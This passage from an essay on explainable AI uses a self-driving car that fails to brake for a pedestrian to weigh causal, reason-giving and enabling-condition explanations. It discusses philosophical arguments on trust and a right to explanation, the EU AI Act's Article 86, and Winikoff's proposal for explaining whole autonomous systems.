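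Someone who thinks all explanation is causal can reply that the investigators stopped testing too soon. They changed what was on the road, but nothing inside the cars. If they set both cars' scores to 0.02, the first car brakes, because the expected cost of continuing is now 20, while the second still continues. If they set both costs of striking a person to 1,000, the second car brakes and the first still continues. The investigators can therefore tell the two cars apart by intervening on these values. Likewise, they could learn why the first car hits so many more people than the third by fitting the first with the third's backup brake.

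On this view, all three kinds of explanation give the same kind of information, about what would have happened if something had been different. A reason-giving explanation covers changes in the quantities the planner weighs, and an enabling-condition explanation covers changes in things that usually stay constant.

The reply works well for software like the planner, where an engineer can find each number and change it. But the tests don't show which number was wrong, because changing either one far enough would have made either car brake.

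| Number changed | First car brakes if it is | Second car brakes if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Above 0.002 | Above 0.04 |
| Cost of striking a person | Above 2,000 | Above 100 |

An engineer could make the first car brake by raising the penalty for striking a person to 20,000. That would have saved the pedestrian, but it would also lower the braking threshold to 0.0001. In daylight, when the scores may be accurate, the car would then brake hard for objects that are almost certainly not people, risking a rear-end collision each time.

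The engineer can see that the first car's score was the mistake only by treating it as an estimate and comparing it with how often people are present. If defensible costs run from 200 to 10,000, as in the earlier example, the second car's cost of 50 is too low. Counting more dusk scenes would not reveal this, because the cost reflects how much the designers cared about not hitting someone.

A reason explanation therefore still adds something after the causal tests are done. From it, the engineer learns which number the car used as a belief and which it used as a value, and so what to check each against. This may itself be causal information, since an estimate changes with the evidence and a cost doesn't, but facts about how the software uses a number can't settle how much a pedestrian's life should count. The engineer can also make the repair without answering Graff's objection that a system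 may not take anything to be a reason, because the repair only requires knowing how the software uses the two numbers.

A car with a single network from cameras to brakes may have no separate score and cost to change, but investigators could test it in more scenes. Suppose that both cars' estimates are accurate in daylight, and that each car comes up behind objects that turn out to be people 3% of the time, with another car following closely. The first car brakes because it gives continuing a cost of 30. The second continues because it gives continuing a cost of only 1.5. A car that fails only at dusk probably has a problem with its estimates, while one that takes the same risks in good light may have a problem with its values. This is weaker evidence than changing the score or cost directly would give, since a badly trained network could give poor estimates in any light.

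A more practical reason to give enabling conditions their own label is that people who build a causal model from one manufacturer's records may otherwise forget to include a brake that none of its cars has ever had.

### Trusting a system without an explanation

Some philosophers think safety requires much less than all three kinds of explanation. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people can trust a model they don't understand if it is reliable and its use is justifiable, meaning that there is an acceptable ethical justification for how the expected benefits and harms are divided among people.

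Nobody fully understands how paracetamol relieves pain, but people trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. Understanding is also not enough for trust. Imagine an algorithm for allocating donated organs that is simple, fair and transparent, except that it cuts patients' chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less.

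Their argument turns on the difference between motivating and normative reasons. They think that explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP promise a model's motivating reasons but can't deliver them, because they only approximate the model afterwards. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can supply without looking inside the model. Babic and colleagues compare this to an appeal in a US federal court. The appeals judge examines the reasons that the trial judge gave, and doesn't ask whether a past career as a prosecutor was what really moved the trial judge. (They accept that a bribe would be an exception.)

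This is a strong argument about whether to let a fleet operate. If regulators know that a fleet hits 20 people in every 1,000 dusk scenes, they can ban it from driving at dusk without knowing whether its estimates or its values are at fault. If a fleet has a very good record in the conditions it will face, they may reasonably let it drive without an explanation of each decision.

The comparison with paracetamol is less convincing for cars. A pharmacy sells the same substance that researchers tested, whereas a manufacturer may update a car's software every few months and then send the car to a city with different streets. Past reliability is weaker evidence after such a change. Knowing that the classifier relies on visible arms and legs would help a regulator predict errors in a place where people wear long winter coats.

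The red sports car example shows that transparency isn't enough for trust, but it also partly counts against the conclusion. The fault came to light because someone could read the algorithm. Overall results might not have revealed it, since few people waiting for an organ drive red sports cars.

Another of their examples shows that a justification can depend on an explanation. During a flu outbreak, a hospital decides to treat the sickest patients first, then finds that it refuses treatment to Black patients four times as often as to White patients. The rule may still be sound if the White patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. Babic and colleagues say the verdict may depend on why the imbalance occurs, which is a causal question about the measure.

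An appeal can ignore the judge's motives because it reviews one verdict at a time, but someone responsible for safety also has to consider future decisions. A judge who favours the police may write sound reasons in one case and still reach a bad verdict in a later one. Similarly, the second car will keep undervaluing pedestrians even if continuing was defensible on one evening.

### Accuracy and human oversight

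Philosophers who think explanations are unnecessary often say that getting more decisions right matters more. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, replies that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because in high-risk uses a person usually decides how to act on the system's output.

In a 2023 experiment he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those who worked alone were right 55.5% of the time. Another group, who could change their answers after seeing the output of an 86% accurate AI system, were right only 53.9% of the time. When the system disagreed with them, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. People can also trust a system too much. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, those with an 85% accurate system made worse decisions than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because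 they put in less effort.

It is less clear that explanations solve this problem. Buijsman admits that in most experiments, showing people feature scores or counterfactuals did little to improve their decisions. He points out that these people also understood the system no better, so the experiments are weak evidence about what real understanding would do. In a few other studies, explanations designed to make the system's answers easier to check reduced over-reliance. This evidence modestly supports explanations in general, and more strongly supports giving people something they can check.

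Buijsman also argues that people need to know the reasons for a decision to correct mistakes in it. Someone can accept all the facts behind a decision and still object to how the decision-maker weighed them, and accuracy figures don't help with that objection. Anyone who wants to challenge the second car's manufacturer is in this position, because the probability was right and only the value was wrong.

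He doesn't conclude that high-risk uses require explainable AI. If an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, he accepts that there is no argument from outcomes against it. What people must be able to explain is the final decision, and an opaque system can contribute to that decision in other ways. Three of his examples show how:

- **Sepsis:** A system suggests possible diagnoses and which tests to run. Doctors then make the diagnosis from the test results, and can explain it without mentioning the system.
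- **Breast cancer screening:** A radiologist and an AI system each examine the scans independently, and a patient has further tests if either finds something suspicious.
- **Health insurance:** A system automatically approves claims with high scores. An employee examines the rest without its help, so a person can explain every rejection.

A car can't wait for a person to review each decision, but the independent backup brake provides a similar check. With this brake, a high score from the opaque classifier can make the car brake, but a low score alone can't make it drive into an obstacle. If the car keeps going, the explanation can be that a simple sensor found nothing ahead. The disadvantage is that the car will also stop for empty cartons, but in the dusk scenes always braking is the better policy anyway.

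This approach reduces the need to explain the classifier, but engineers would still have to explain the backup when it failed. They would also have to know that the backup was independent of the classifier. If both used the same cameras, a smear on one lens could cause both to fail.

### A right to an explanation

Engineers can often demand information that the people affected by a decision can't. Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that those people have a right to it. As Buijsman summarises her argument, they need explanations to advocate for themselves, both to work out how to reach their goals under a system of rules and to get mistakes corrected afterwards.

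Taylor agrees that explanations would be valuable, but says a right to them exists only if the benefits also justify the burden of providing them. In her account, a satisfactory explanation identifies something that made a difference to the decision, and does so in a way that suits the person's purpose. A rejected borrower may want to know what to change before applying again. Someone checking the bank for discrimination also needs to know why loan history counts, and so may need the reasons behind the decision.

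She sees three problems with a right to such explanations:

- It may be impossible to find out what made the difference in a complex, opaque system.
- It may make no sense to ask an automated system for its reasons. She compares this to asking a cloud why it rained on you.
- Companies and public bodies would have to reveal far more about their decisions than anyone ever demanded of bank managers.

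Taylor therefore recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes, as Babic and colleagues partly do, though she says it is unclear how well this would serve all the purposes of an explanation. It would probably serve the rejected borrower badly, because she can't learn what to change from figures on who gets mortgages. The second problem also looks less serious for the second car than for a cloud. Designers chose the cost of 50, so people can ask them why. Taylor allows that a system may reflect its owner's reasons in this way, but warns that companies often keep those reasons secret.

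In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject such a right in most cases. They consider a right to an explanation of a particular official decision, a right based on the idea that public decisions need reasons the public can accept, and a right to an explanation of a whole system. They argue that each is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or a poor way to achieve its supporters' aims. They also see no good ground for demanding more justification of automated decisions than of other decisions in similar policy areas.

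Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is occasionally the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a general right to an explanation for individuals. Rarity matters less for safety, because the rare failures are the ones investigators want to understand. Even if Karlan and Kugelberg are right about individuals, a regulator could still have good grounds to demand an explanation after a serious accident.

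### What Article 86 requires

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of output from certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

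The pedestrian in the car case would probably get nothing from Article 86. It covers only the systems in Annex III of the Act, which lists areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. It also expressly excludes point 2 of that annex, which covers safety components used in managing road traffic, utilities and critical digital infrastructure.

The Act's timetable limits the right further. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the think tank Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and Article 86 has formally applied since then. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before that date. Even afterwards, the Act will apply to high-risk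 systems already on the market only if their designs change significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Article 86 doesn't mention causes, reasons or enabling conditions. A bank might satisfy it by saying that its system scored the application and that a short loan history lowered the score. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must allow people to challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, the bank's answer may be inadequate, because the applicant could correct an error in her loan history but couldn't argue that the bank was wrong to count it.

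### Joining explanations from several components

Someone who does need several kinds of explanation has to get them from different parts of a system. In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff points out that researchers mostly explain one component at a time, and he proposes a design for explaining the whole system. The half-hidden pedestrian in the car case comes from his opening scenario, in which an investigator asks the car why it didn't stop. The car replies that another car was close behind and that it couldn't perform an alternative manoeuvre. The investigator asks about the manoeuvre and eventually learns that the image-processing software failed to recognise the pedestrian because of her packages.

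The design has four main parts:

1. A recorder for each component stores what that component did. Winikoff calls these "black boxes", in the sense of an aircraft's flight recorder.
2. An explainer for each component uses a method that suits it. For example, a program that reads goals and beliefs can explain a BDI planner, and a different method can explain an image classifier.
3. A single interface passes the user's questions to the explainers, so the user doesn't need to know how the system works inside.
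4. A model of the user records what that person already knows, so that the interface can leave it out.

An answer can include a level of confidence and a link to another component. In the car case, the planner's explainer would report that continuing had a lower cost than braking because the object was very unlikely to be a person. A link would take the follow-up question to the classifier's explainer, which could rerun the image without the packages and report that the score rises to 0.6. The investigator would thus get a reason explanation and then a causal one. For the second car, the planner's explainer could give the probability of 0.02 and the cost of 50, and an attentive investigator would notice that cost.

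The design is a proposal, and Winikoff lists problems that engineers still have to solve before they can build it:

- **Where to send a question:** The system could label each action with the component that chose it, but several components may share one decision. There may even be no single responsible component, as when several agents interact. An investigator of the break-in at Hugging Face would face this problem, since many of the agents there were responding to one another's messages.
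- **How explainers get their information:** An explainer that uses only the recorder stays separate from the system but may need a great deal of data. One that can also run the component again needs less, but engineers have to decide how the two will communicate.
- **What to record:** A complete record could be too large to keep. A partial one might leave out the links between components, or the alternatives that a question such as "why didn't you swerve?" asks about.
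- **How to prove that an explanation is honest:** The recorders have to be tamper-proof, for instance by using encryption or separate hardware.
- **How much the explainers should know about the user:** Sharing the user model could save them from producing details that the interface would only remove.

Unlike tamper-proofing, separate recorders could also expose a wiring fault that kept the car moving whatever the planner chose. An investigator could compare the planner's commands with what reached the brakes, if both were recorded.

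Enabling conditions fit less easily into the design. Each explainer belongs to a component, so none would mention a backup brake that nobody fitted. An investigator could get truthful answers from the interface to every question about the planner and the classifier without learning that the brake was missing. Winikoff recognises that a lawsuit may require the further information that Buiten and colleagues list, but he leaves open how to collect it. For the car case, a useful start would be a list of the safeguards the manufacturer considered but left out, with its reasons.
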